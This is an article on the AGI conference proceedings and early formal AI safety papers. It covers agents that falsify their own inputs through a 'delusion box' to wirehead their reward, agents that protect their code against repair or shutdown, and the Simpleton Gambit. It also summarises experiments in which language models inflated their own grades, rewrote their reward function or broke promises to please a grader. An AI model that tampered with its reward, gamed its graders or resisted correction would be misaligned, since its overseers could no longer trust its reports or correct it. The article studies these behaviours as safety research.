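# The Springer proceedings of the AGI conferences and their early papers on AI safety

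## The AGI conferences, their Springer volumes and the ideal agent model

The annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), hosted by the nonprofit AGI Society, covers research on AI able to handle the whole range of problems that humans can. Since 2011, Springer has published the conference papers in Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence (LNAI), its book series for AI conference proceedings. The first volume opens with two papers by Laurent Orseau, then at the French institutes AgroParisTech and INRA, and Mark Ring, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA. Orseau and Ring asked what an ideally rational agent would do if it could falsify its own inputs or rewrite its own code. Both papers are early formal treatments of problems now studied in AI safety.

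The organisers' website, AGI Conference, dates the series to 2008. A workshop preceded it in Washington, DC, in May 2006. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang edited the workshop's proceedings, and they edited those of the 2008 conference at the University of Memphis with Stan Franklin. Goertzel now chairs the AGI Society, and he co-edited the proceedings of ten of the fifteen conferences from 2011 to 2025.

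In their preface to the 2011 volume, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011) explained why they wanted a separate conference. They recalled that AI began as an attempt to build "thinking machines" with human-like general intelligence, but that this proved so hard that most researchers turned to "narrow AI", systems that do one tightly limited task. The editors wanted to return to the original goal, and they described the AGI meetings as "the only major conference series devoted wholly and specifically to" it. Some of the people who shared that aim in 2011 were established in the field. The conference met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Peter Norvig of Google, co-author of the field's most cited textbook, gave a keynote. The programme committee included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind.

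### From IOS Press to Springer

IOS Press published the 2006 workshop papers and the 2008 proceedings in its series Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence and Applications, according to the page *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* in the computer science bibliography dblp. The page lists no volume or publisher for the 2009 meeting in Arlington, Virginia, or the 2010 meeting in Lugano. Springer began publishing the proceedings with the fourth conference, in 2011.

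After the move to Springer, the papers appeared regularly with a major scientific publisher, in a series of refereed proceedings that also covers many other AI conferences. dblp also indexes the earlier 2008 volume, so papers did not need to be in the Springer series to be findable.

LNAI is a subseries of Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS), and the two share one numbering sequence. The 2011 book is therefore LNAI 6830 on its title page and LNCS 6830 in dblp. Springer lists the next volume, Bach, Goertzel and Iklé's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), as both LNAI 7716 and LNCS 7716.

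| Conference | Place | LNAI volume | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Mountain View | 6830 | 103 | 28 full, 26 short |
| 2012 | Oxford | 7716 | 80 | 34 full |
| 2015 | Berlin | 9205 | 72 | 41 |
| 2017 | Melbourne | 10414 | 35 | 24 regular, 1 short |
| 2019 | Shenzhen | 11654 | 30 | 16 full, 5 posters |
| 2024 | Seattle | 14951 | 55 | 25 |
| 2025 | Reykjavik | 16057, 16058 | 179 | 72 full |
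| 2026 | San Francisco | two parts | 167 | 60 full |

Every Springer volume bears the same title, so only the editors and the year tell them apart. Submissions shrank after 2011: Bach and colleagues had 80 to choose from, Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov had 72 in 2015, and the totals for Everitt, Goertzel and Potapov (2017) and Hammer, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) were 35 and 30. As the pile got smaller, the editors printed more of it. They took about seven in ten submissions in 2017 and 2019, counting short papers and posters, against roughly half in 2011 on the same count. (The 2011 rate for full papers alone, the category in which Orseau and Ring published, was 27%.)

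The recovery is recent. Thórisson, Isaev and Sheikhlar (2024) accepted 25 of 55 submissions. In 2025 submissions more than tripled to 179, and Springer split the proceedings into two volumes for the first time (Iklé, Kolonin and Bennett, 2025). A bookseller's listing of the 2026 proceedings (Iklé, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures, 60 papers and 167 submissions, for each of the two parts, so they most likely cover both parts together.

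### An agent that weighs every computable world

Orseau and Ring built their agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. The model is abstract but has few parts. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, sat on the conference's steering committee in 2011.

At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and then receives an observation *o*ₜ from its environment. An observation is anything the agent perceives, such as a camera image, a line of text or a score. The history *h* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and |*h*| is its length. The history is the agent's only evidence about the world. The notation *ha* means the history *h* followed by the action *a*, and *hao* means *ha* followed by the observation *o*.

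The agent does not know which environment it is in. The model assumes only that the environment is computable, meaning that some program *q* takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations. A program is consistent with a history if, given the history's actions, it outputs exactly the history's observations. Every program is a candidate at first. The agent learns only by eliminating the programs that would have produced a different observation from the one it receives.

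Many programs always remain consistent with the history, so the agent also needs a way to rank them. A prior, *ρ*, gives each program a positive weight before any evidence arrives. In AIXI the weight is 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the length of program *q* in bits. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight. Simple explanations therefore start with more weight than complicated ones. Orseau and Ring allowed other priors, provided that the weights have a finite sum. They wrote *ρ*(*h*) for the total weight of all programs consistent with the history *h*, which never rises as evidence comes in.

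The agent uses these weights to make predictions. The probability *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) that it assigns to an observation *o*, after history *h* and action *a*, is the share of the surviving weight belonging to programs that would produce *o* next.

Two more functions determine how the agent uses its predictions. The utility function, *u*(*h*), gives each history a value, normally between 0 and 1. The horizon function, *w*(*t*, *k*), sets how much weight an agent deciding at step *t* gives to utility at a later step *k*. Its values must have a finite sum, because otherwise an endless future could have infinite value and the agent could not compare plans.

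The value of a history then follows from two equations, each of which calls on the other:

*v*ₜ(*h*) = *w*(*t*, |*h*|) · *u*(*h*) + maxₐ *v*ₜ(*ha*)

*v*ₜ(*ha*) = Σₒ *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) · *v*ₜ(*hao*)

In the first equation, the value of a history is its utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best action available next (maxₐ picks the largest value over all actions). In the second, the value of an action is an average over all the observations that might follow, weighted by their probability (Σₒ is a sum over observations). The calculation covers all possible futures, alternating between the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The agent then takes the action with the highest value, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

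For example, suppose only two programs remain, one three bits long and the other four. (Real candidates would be vastly longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the agent gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. It can pull one of two levers, and its utility is the payment it observes. Lever A pays 1 in the longer program's world and nothing in the shorter one's. Lever B pays 0.4 in both. If only the next step counts, A has an expected utility of 1/3 and B has one of 0.4, so the agent pulls B.

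If two steps count equally, pulling B twice yields 0.8. Pulling A first reveals which world the agent is in. With probability 1/3 it earns 1 and can earn it again, and with probability 2/3 it earns nothing and falls back on B for 0.4. The average is about 0.93, so A is now the better first move. The agent experiments without being given a rule to explore, because it plans ahead and can use what it learns. It stops when the expected gain no longer makes up for the reward it would give up by experimenting.

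For comparison, Orseau and Ring defined a second version of each agent, marked *μ*, that already knows the true program of its environment and always computes the best action. A learning agent is asymptotically optimal if, given the same history, the fraction of its choices that differ from the *μ* version's shrinks towards zero, so early mistakes do not disqualify it.

### Four agents with one design

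The equations do not specify the utility function. Hutter's AIXI seeks reward. In the two papers, Orseau and Ring kept AIXI's framework and used it with four different utility functions, each with a suitable horizon.

The familiar reinforcement-learning agent receives observations with two parts, ordinary information about the world and a reward *r* between 0 and 1. Its utility is the latest reward, *u*(*h*) = *r* at step |*h*|. The agent gives full weight to all rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead, *m*, and ignores later ones. AIXI is this agent with the prior 2^(−|*q*|). Because the agent's utility comes from an external signal, its designers have to make sure the signal tracks what they want.

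A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its designers instead write the goal into the agent as a function *g* of the observations, which can be of any complexity. Utility is 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal and 0 at every other step, and the agent can reach the goal only once. The horizon function, 2^(*t*−*k*), encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly by halving the value of success with each step of delay. Although the goal is internal, the agent still judges success by what it observes.

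The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 when it doesn't. It predicts the observation with the greatest surviving weight behind it, as in Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs behind the predicted observation outweighed those behind the actual one. With AIXI's prior, the agent makes at most about 100 wrong predictions in an environment whose program is 100 bits long. In the lever example, this agent would pull B, because it can predict the result with certainty.

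The knowledge-seeking agent would pull A. Its utility is −*ρ*(*h*), the negative of the surviving weight, so it does better the more weight its observations eliminate. Lever B leaves both programs, with a total weight of 3/16, while lever A always eliminates one and leaves 1/8 or 1/16. Orseau and Ring likened this to people running experiments to find out what kind of universe they live in. The agent values only how much it will know *m* steps ahead, so it will accept uninformative steps that lead to informative ones.

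The levers show that prediction and knowledge can conflict as aims, even though they sound the same. A world that has become perfectly predictable is ideal for the prediction-seeker but leaves the knowledge-seeker nothing more to learn.

Orseau and Ring declared that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but the knowledge-seeker's utility, −*ρ*(*h*), is negative. This slip is harmless if the weights add up to at most 1, because 1 − *ρ*(*h*) then lies in the right range. Since the horizon counts a single future step, adding 1 raises the value of every action equally and doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

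### Why study a machine that nobody can build

No computer can run any of these agents. They would have to check every possible program against the history, and no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a billion steps without output will ever produce any. Orseau and Ring acknowledged this and explained in a footnote that only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that this guarantee is useful for exploring the limits of agents that people could build.

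A real system can behave badly for many reasons. It may have learned too little or not planned far enough ahead, and a better algorithm or a faster computer might fix that. Those explanations don't apply to an ideal agent. If it still does something its designers would hate, the fault lies in its utility function or in the way it is connected to the world, and more intelligence will not fix it.

A result about the limit does not show how capable a practical system must become before it behaves in the same way, or whether its particular shortcuts would make it behave differently. Orseau and Ring also mostly presented their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems, explaining that proofs would need far more formalism and space.

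The standard model's remaining assumption was that the agent stands outside its environment, where nothing can affect its sensors or program. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring thought this plainly unrealistic, since a real machine is part of the world it acts on. "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents" lets the agent rewrite its own code and presents it with a dilemma called the Simpleton Gambit. "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" adds a "delusion box", through which the agent can alter its observations before it receives them. All four utility functions depend only on the history of actions and observations, so the agent can use the box to influence its own utility.

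## Agents that falsify their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave the example of a robot that is rewarded for driving forward without hitting anything and soon learns to drive in circles. Their more general worry was that a capable agent may find a shortcut to high utility that its designers did not intend, because it has a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors. They represented all such shortcuts with one imaginary device, the delusion box, and asked which of their four agents would use it.

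### How the delusion box works

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and Ring and Orseau called the rest of the world the inner environment. Each action has two parts, *a*ₜ = ⟨*d*ₜ, *a*ᵉₜ⟩. The part *a*ᵉₜ is an ordinary action, such as pulling a lever, and the inner environment returns an observation *o*ᵉₜ. The part *d*ₜ is a program the agent writes. The box runs this program on the observation, and the agent receives only the result, *o*ₜ = *d*ₜ(*o*ᵉₜ). The first program copies its input, so the agent at first sees the world as it is. At any later step it can load another program, such as one that outputs a picture of a tidy room whatever the camera shows.

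Two assumptions make the box free to use. The inner environment cannot read the program, so nothing in the world reacts to the deception. The agent's code is also fixed, so no harm can come to the agent while it ignores its surroundings. (Ring and Orseau lifted this second assumption later in the paper.)

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. The box is a hypothesis like any other, and the agent's credence in it, *P*, is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs containing a box. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent has already explored enough to make *P* as high as their arguments require. An agent that stopped experimenting early might never reach that level of credence.

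### When three of the agents start to cheat

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can load a program that overwrites the reward with 1, the maximum. This is called wireheading, which means obtaining reward by tampering with its source or signal instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) called the delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment for agents with a reward signal.

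Cheating carries a risk, because the box may not exist. Let *r* be the average reward that the agent earns honestly in a world with a box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't, so the attempt is worth at least *P*. If it works honestly, it gets *r* when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't, so honest work is worth at most *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*). Cheating is certainly better once

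*P* > *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*), which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent with an average honest reward of 0.5 therefore uses the box no later than when its credence passes 2/3, and one with an honest reward of 0.9 no later than about 0.91. The agent may well start earlier, since the calculation assumes a perfect score for honest work in every world without a box. If honest work paid 0.5 in both kinds of world, a credence just over 0.5 would be enough. The formula also implies that the incentive to fake is strongest on hard tasks and disappears only when the agent already earns the maximum reward.

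The goal-seeking agent can prefer the box at a far lower credence, *P*, that it exists. Suppose the honest route to its goal takes 10 actions, while 3 false observations would satisfy the goal function. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so honest success is worth 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. Faked success is worth 2^(−3), or 1/8, if the box exists, so its expected value is *P*/8. Faking is the better choice when *P* exceeds 1/128. In general, the threshold is 2^(|*o*⁺| − *l*), where |*o*⁺| is the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal and *l* is the number of honest actions. Each extra honest action halves the threshold, so if the honest route took 20 actions and the fake still took 3 observations, *P* would only have to exceed 1/131,072.

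The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its inputs easy to predict. It can make about 100 errors while learning a world with a 100-bit program. But if all programs containing a box have a combined weight of 2^(−10), about 10 errors are enough to convince it that its world has some kind of box. Once worlds with a box hold more than half of the surviving weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros, and makes no more errors.

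These agents differ in how much of their input they must falsify. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, and Ring and Orseau compared this self-imposed blindness to human drug use. The reinforcement learner needs to falsify only the reward, so it can leave the rest of the observation alone and go on reasoning about its surroundings. This makes it more worrying, because it can still see and act but no longer has any incentive to do its task.

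### The agent that leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by eliminating programs, and using the box hinders this. When the agent writes its own observations, every program with a box predicts exactly what the agent wrote, so none of them is eliminated. Even random-looking digits would teach the agent nothing, because it knows the program that produced them. In the example above, the combined weight of the surviving programs would never fall below 2^(−10). If the agent observes the inner environment instead, it can reduce this weight towards 2^(−100), the weight of the true program alone.

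Ring and Orseau claimed only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box. It might try the box to learn how it works, and it has no reason to avoid programs that re-encode the observations without losing information.

From this they concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to implement an AGI, but their argument is not a proof and covers only the optimal version of the agent, which already knows the true program of its environment and plans accordingly. They wrote only that they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. That is plausible, but a learner must first find out which of its actions blind it, and they did not work through how it would do so.

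Even a proof would leave a larger problem, because Ring and Orseau's test was whether an agent behaves as designed, and the knowledge-seeker's design takes no account of people. Its utility, −*ρ*(*h*), rises with any informative observation, whether the experiment behind it is harmless or destroys a city. Designers also cannot assign such an agent a task. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objected that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, whereas designers need a remedy that works for agents with many different purposes.

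### Dewey's uncertainty about what to value

Daniel Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, offered a more general remedy in "Learning What to Value", a six-page paper in the volume that Schmidhuber and colleagues edited. He started from the same problem with reward, though he did not use the delusion box. A reinforcement learner's final goal is reward, and it serves human goals only while that is the best way to get reward. Its designers therefore have to block every other way. As the agent becomes more intelligent, it gets better both at the task and at finding ways they missed.

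Dewey also argued that such an agent would keep gathering energy, space and time, and would resist interference, so that nobody could ever cut off its reward. Because it maximises expected future reward, it would not become sated with pleasure as people do and drift into a harmless stupor.

His first step was to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function *U* over the whole history of actions and observations. A well-designed *U* estimates from the history what has happened in the real world and assigns a value to it. Tampering with a sensor leaves traces in the history, so *U* would treat the sensor's later readings as unreliable, and the agent would gain nothing. The argument takes up a few lines of a footnote and depends heavily on *U* being "properly designed".

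Designers rarely know the right *U* in advance, so Dewey's second step was to give the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for judging how probable each one is, given the history. The value of a history *h* is then an average over the pool:

Σ_U *U*(*h*) · *P*(*U* | *h*)

Suppose a household agent has two candidate utility functions, one that gives 1 for a cleared desk and another that gives 1 for a desk left as it was. If the agent gives the first a probability of 0.6, clearing the desk has an expected value of 0.6 and leaving it has one of 0.4. If it can first ask the owner, and the answer settles which function is right, the expected value is 1. The agent therefore asks, and it has no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

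An agent could benefit from skewed evidence if one candidate is easier to satisfy than the others. For example, an agent that is good at clearing desks and bad at everything else would benefit if the evidence favoured clearing desks. Dewey's answer was that an agent cannot deliberately change the probability of any candidate, as long as *P* obeys the axioms of probability. An answer that the agent has bullied out of the owner is not evidence of the owner's wishes, so it would not affect a sound *P*. But this works only if *P* represents the owner's values as a fixed fact to be discovered. If every "yes" were counted as sincere, the agent would benefit from bullying the owner.

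Later papers examined this weakness. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguished agents that delude themselves to satisfy a utility function directly from agents that do so to shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described an "indifferent" agent that pursues one utility function before a change and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. He suggested it as a template for more complicated agents. Dewey called the choice of the pool and the probabilities "crucial and non-trivial", and did not present value learning as a full design for a safe agent.

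### Hibbard's utility from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison found his remedy by thinking about his dogs. He could not see them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves, and his evidence about them came from a mental model of the house. A film on television would change what he saw but not his beliefs about the dogs.

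Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the program *q* that best explains its history, taking account of both how well the program fits and how simple it is. Then it computes utility from the internal states of that program:

*u*(*h*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

Here *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, and the sum weights each history by its probability. A designer might define *u*_q as 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. A false medical report from the delusion box would not raise this utility, because the agent's model represents the report separately from John Smith and includes the fact that the agent ordered it.

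In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, the world contains a hidden switch that stays in one position for four steps and then moves to a random position. A sensor shows the switch's position, but the agent can override the sensor with any reading. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. With the sensor working, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it has an even chance on every step, and the average falls to 0.5. If the designers had scored guesses against the sensor's reading instead, the agent would have averaged 1 by overriding the sensor.

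The example shows only a limited incentive to observe accurately, because once the agent has learned the four-step rhythm, it needs to look only once per cycle, just after the switch may have moved. It loses nothing by deceiving itself on the other three steps. Hibbard acknowledged the general limit that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it has no incentive to keep its observations accurate. The incentive lasts only where random events keep producing new information, as in his other example, where the hidden sequence has a 1% chance of being broken at every step and old observations gradually lose their value.

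Hibbard said that his result did not contradict Ring and Orseau's, because their agents compute utility from observations alone, while his agent also uses its actions and so can account for having blocked its own view. That explanation is incomplete, because the prediction-seeker's utility also depends on its actions, through the programs it uses to predict, and it still chooses the box. Hibbard's agent avoids the box because its utility refers to something in the world that it can track only by looking.

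The approach has other limits, most of which Hibbard acknowledged. He gave two examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. The designers must describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model or several things at once. The model must also be accurate. Hibbard later gave the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair, though he added that an agent with so poor a model would have simpler problems than wireheading. Everitt and Hutter found that some utility functions defined on states of the world directly endorse self-delusion, so defining utility this way does not guarantee that an agent will avoid it.

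At the 2012 AGI conference Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, turned to the harder matter of what the utility function should contain. People cannot write down their values accurately, so a machine would have to learn them, but a machine able to do that might already be dangerous. He proposed to split the work between two agents:

- The first agent only learns. It watches people interact with many "surrogate" AI agents and reports the most probable model of the world, including a model of each person's values. Its score depends entirely on events that have already happened, so it cannot raise the score by influencing anyone.
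- The second agent acts. It shows simulated futures to the modelled people, asks each to rate them between 0 and 1, and combines the ratings in a way that gives extra weight to improving the lowest ones.

The second agent uses people's values as they were when it began, so it gains nothing by making people easier to please. It also counts only the people alive at that time, so it has no incentive to create new people who are easily satisfied. Hibbard thought the agent should periodically update both the values and the set of people it counts, but admitted that this had its own risks.

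Hibbard wrote that he could not prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He noted that the modelled people would be looking at a future rather than living in it, and that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. The plan also assumes that safe, human-level surrogate agents already exist, and building those is a large part of the problem it is meant to solve.

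### Tampering in trained language models

For years the delusion box had few counterparts in experiments. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) cited Ring and Orseau and built a simple counterpart by letting language models grade their own work. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, film-review classification and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, an external score served as the reward. In a second, the models also graded themselves but the grade had no effect, and in a third, the models' own grade was the reward.

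The results were starkest for summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. With external scoring, both were around 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted toward the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the gap came from overconfidence rather than the incentive. For reviews, the gap was smaller but easier to attribute to the incentive. It was about 0.20 when grades counted, and there was none, or even slight underconfidence, when they didn't. Cheating did not always replace doing the task, as Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

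Africa and Ting also proved that cheating is optimal if it is always available and always earns the maximum reward, which is the special case of Ring and Orseau's threshold where *P* is 1. The trained models did not calculate this. Training makes any behavior that earned a high reward more likely to recur, so a model that happens to give itself a high mark will do so more often, without any concept of reward.

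Some language models have also rewritten their own reward function. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, they did so without being trained to, after practising on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below 1% and cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

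The 2011 reinforcement learner pursues reward by definition, but whether a trained model does is an empirical question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure this. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The two copies' documents gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

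They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. An ideal reward-maximiser with firm beliefs about the grader would show a gap of 100 points.

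Deliberately training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect. The ordinary version shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

This work measures the disposition that would make a delusion box attractive, not wireheading itself, since the models had no means of altering the reward. The 2011 agents have that disposition in full from the first step and in every situation, whereas trained models develop it during training and show it to varying degrees depending on the situation. A trained model may attend to its grader in a coding task and ignore it in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

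## Self-modification and survival

An agent with a delusion box can falsify what it perceives, but its program stays fixed. In "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents", Orseau and Ring let the agent rewrite its program too, and then let the environment read the program. In the companion paper, the environment can also change it.

### An agent that chooses its successor

Orseau and Ring split the agent into its code and an imaginary oracle that runs the code. The code, a text of perhaps tens of kilobytes, exists in the real world and can therefore change. The oracle finishes any computation instantly, even an infinite one. At each step the oracle runs the current code on the history, and the code outputs an ordinary action *a* and the code *c* that the oracle will run next.

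The standard value equations assume that the agent will go on picking the best action at every later step. A self-modifying agent cannot assume this, because a different program may be making the choices by then. Its initial code therefore replaces "the best action next" with whatever the new code would do:

*v*ₜ(*h*, ⟨*a*, *c*⟩) = Σₒ *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) · [*w*(*t*, |*h′*|) · *u*(*h′*) + *v*ₜ(*h′*, *c*(*h′*))]

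Here *h′* is the history *hao*, and *c*(*h′*) is the action and code that the new program would output after that history. The functions *ρ*, *u* and *w* are those of the present agent, so the agent judges the results a successor would bring by its present utility function, not by the successor's.

In the earlier example with two levers and two steps to go, an agent that keeps its code expects to earn about 0.93, because it can respond to what it sees. A successor that always pulls lever B would earn 0.8, and one that always pulls lever A would earn about 0.67. A third successor might always pull A but also assign itself a utility of 1 whatever happens. The present agent would still value that successor at about 0.67, because it values successors by the payments they would earn.

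Orseau and Ring concluded that such an agent will not make itself worse and may never need to change its code. If some simple program would perform best, the agent can imitate that program and still be able to change its behavior later. This works only as long as the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its code.

### The Simpleton Gambit

An environment that can read an agent's code can distinguish an agent that is a simple program from one that only acts like it. Orseau and Ring illustrate the resulting dilemma with a scientist you trust completely, who offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal forever, but as intelligent as a stone. The operation has a small chance of going wrong. In the formal version, the environment gives the agent what it values only if the agent replaces its code with a "simpleton", a program that takes action 0 at every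 step.

The reinforcement-learning agent accepts the offer once it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. This confidence threshold has the same form as the one for the delusion box. The goal-seeking agent accepts if its goal turns out to be unreachable any other way. It tries the alternatives first, and as they fail, the worlds in which only the operation works eventually hold more than half of the remaining weight.

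The prediction-seeking agent is offered a world that becomes easy to predict if it accepts the modification and stays complex if it refuses. The version that already knows its environment accepts immediately. Orseau and Ring could not determine whether the learning version would accept, because by the time it understands the offer, it may already predict so well that it has little to gain.

The knowledge-seeking agent, which leaves the delusion box alone, also accepts the operation. Its environment produces dull observations before the operation and complex ones after it. The agent eventually learns everything it can from the dull observations, and then it can get more information only by accepting. It agrees to become a stone, despite seeking knowledge, because its utility depends on how many programs the history rules out, whether or not it understands that history.

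Only the survival agent is sure to refuse the gambit. Orseau and Ring defined it as an agent whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original code and 0 otherwise. The gambit can't even be posed to this agent without contradiction, because it would have to offer maximum utility in exchange for changing its code, which reduces its utility to zero.

The gambit also undermined the usual test of a learning agent, which compares its choices with those of an informed agent given the same history. A learner can pass by turning itself into a simpleton on the first step, because the informed agent has to follow the same history and so becomes a simpleton too. From then on, the two always make the same choices.

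Orseau and Ring tried counting the learner's later mistakes against it, by comparing it with an informed agent that keeps its code. Under that rule, no reinforcement learner can be optimal in every environment. If it always refuses the gambit, it loses out wherever the offer is genuine. If it ever accepts, then in some environment the offer is a trick, and the learner, now a simpleton, earns nothing from then on, while the informed agent can still act. They found no consistent replacement for the old test.

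"Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents" reports an "impression" that sufficiently complex agents will accept the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of high utility in exchange for becoming stupid, and that simpler agents are harder to tempt. Its arguments show only that most of the agents it considers would accept such an offer in some environment. The paper does not indicate how common such environments are.

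### How a reward-seeker becomes a survivor

In the companion paper, Ring and Orseau moved the agent's code into the environment, which can overwrite it, though the oracle still runs it. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action, a program for the delusion box, and a proposal for its next code. The environment returns an observation and the agent's actual next code. This makes the agent mortal, because a change to its code can leave it unable to pursue its utility.

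Their main result is that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like a survival agent. The argument concerns the optimal version of each agent, which knows its environment, and it needs two special assumptions. One is that the agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton, which repeats a single action and makes the box output zeros. The other is that the agent can overwrite its reward and still receive all the true information about the world, including the true reward. The argument has four steps:

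1. While the original code is running, the agent sets the box to show a reward of 1. Intact code therefore means maximum reward.
2. If the code is not intact, it is the simpleton's, and the reward is 0. Maximum reward therefore means intact code.
3. The reward is thus 1 at exactly those steps at which the code is the original, which is how the survival agent's utility works.
4. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they value every future alike and deal with the outside world in the same way.

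The argument depends heavily on the assumption that there are only two programs. Suppose a third program did nothing except hold the reward at 1. In a safe world the agent would lose nothing by becoming that program, so step 2 would fail. The agent would then protect whatever kept its reward high, which need not be its original code. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect a learning agent to come to behave like the optimal one, but they did not prove it.

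Even so, under this argument the outcome could be worse than an agent that sits idle with its box, because anyone who might repair the agent or switch it off threatens its reward.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder choice, because the box keeps them from seeing any danger. Ring and Orseau suggested that the goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to stay alive to learn, which makes it more timid, but survival alone has no value to it. A survival agent may stop learning altogether. If the world deletes its code for one step whenever it tries a certain action, it eventually stops trying that action and never discovers whether the danger has passed.

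The knowledge-seeker's acceptance of the gambit therefore counts against Ring and Orseau's preference for it as a basis for AGI. Orseau acknowledged another defect in MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. The 2011 version works only in deterministic worlds, and in a random one it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. He was then finishing a version with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that was meant to fix this.

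### When agents keep their goals

At the first AGI conference, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent is more likely to reach a goal if its future versions also pursue it. He also discussed some exceptions.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this into theorems and found that it depends on how the agent calculates value. They compared three kinds of agent, each able to change itself in any way at any time.

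| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future choices to come from | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present or future policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | makes only harmless changes |

In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose a reward of 1 at every future step is worth 10 in total, and the agent averages 0.5 per step by playing well but would average 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 5 and makes the change. The realistic agent compares 1 with 5 and declines. The ignorant agent expects 5 either way because it doesn't realise that the change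 would affect its play, so it may ruin its own play by accident.

Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless as judged by its original utility function. The stronger result is more useful for safety because it holds for whichever optimal policy the agent follows.

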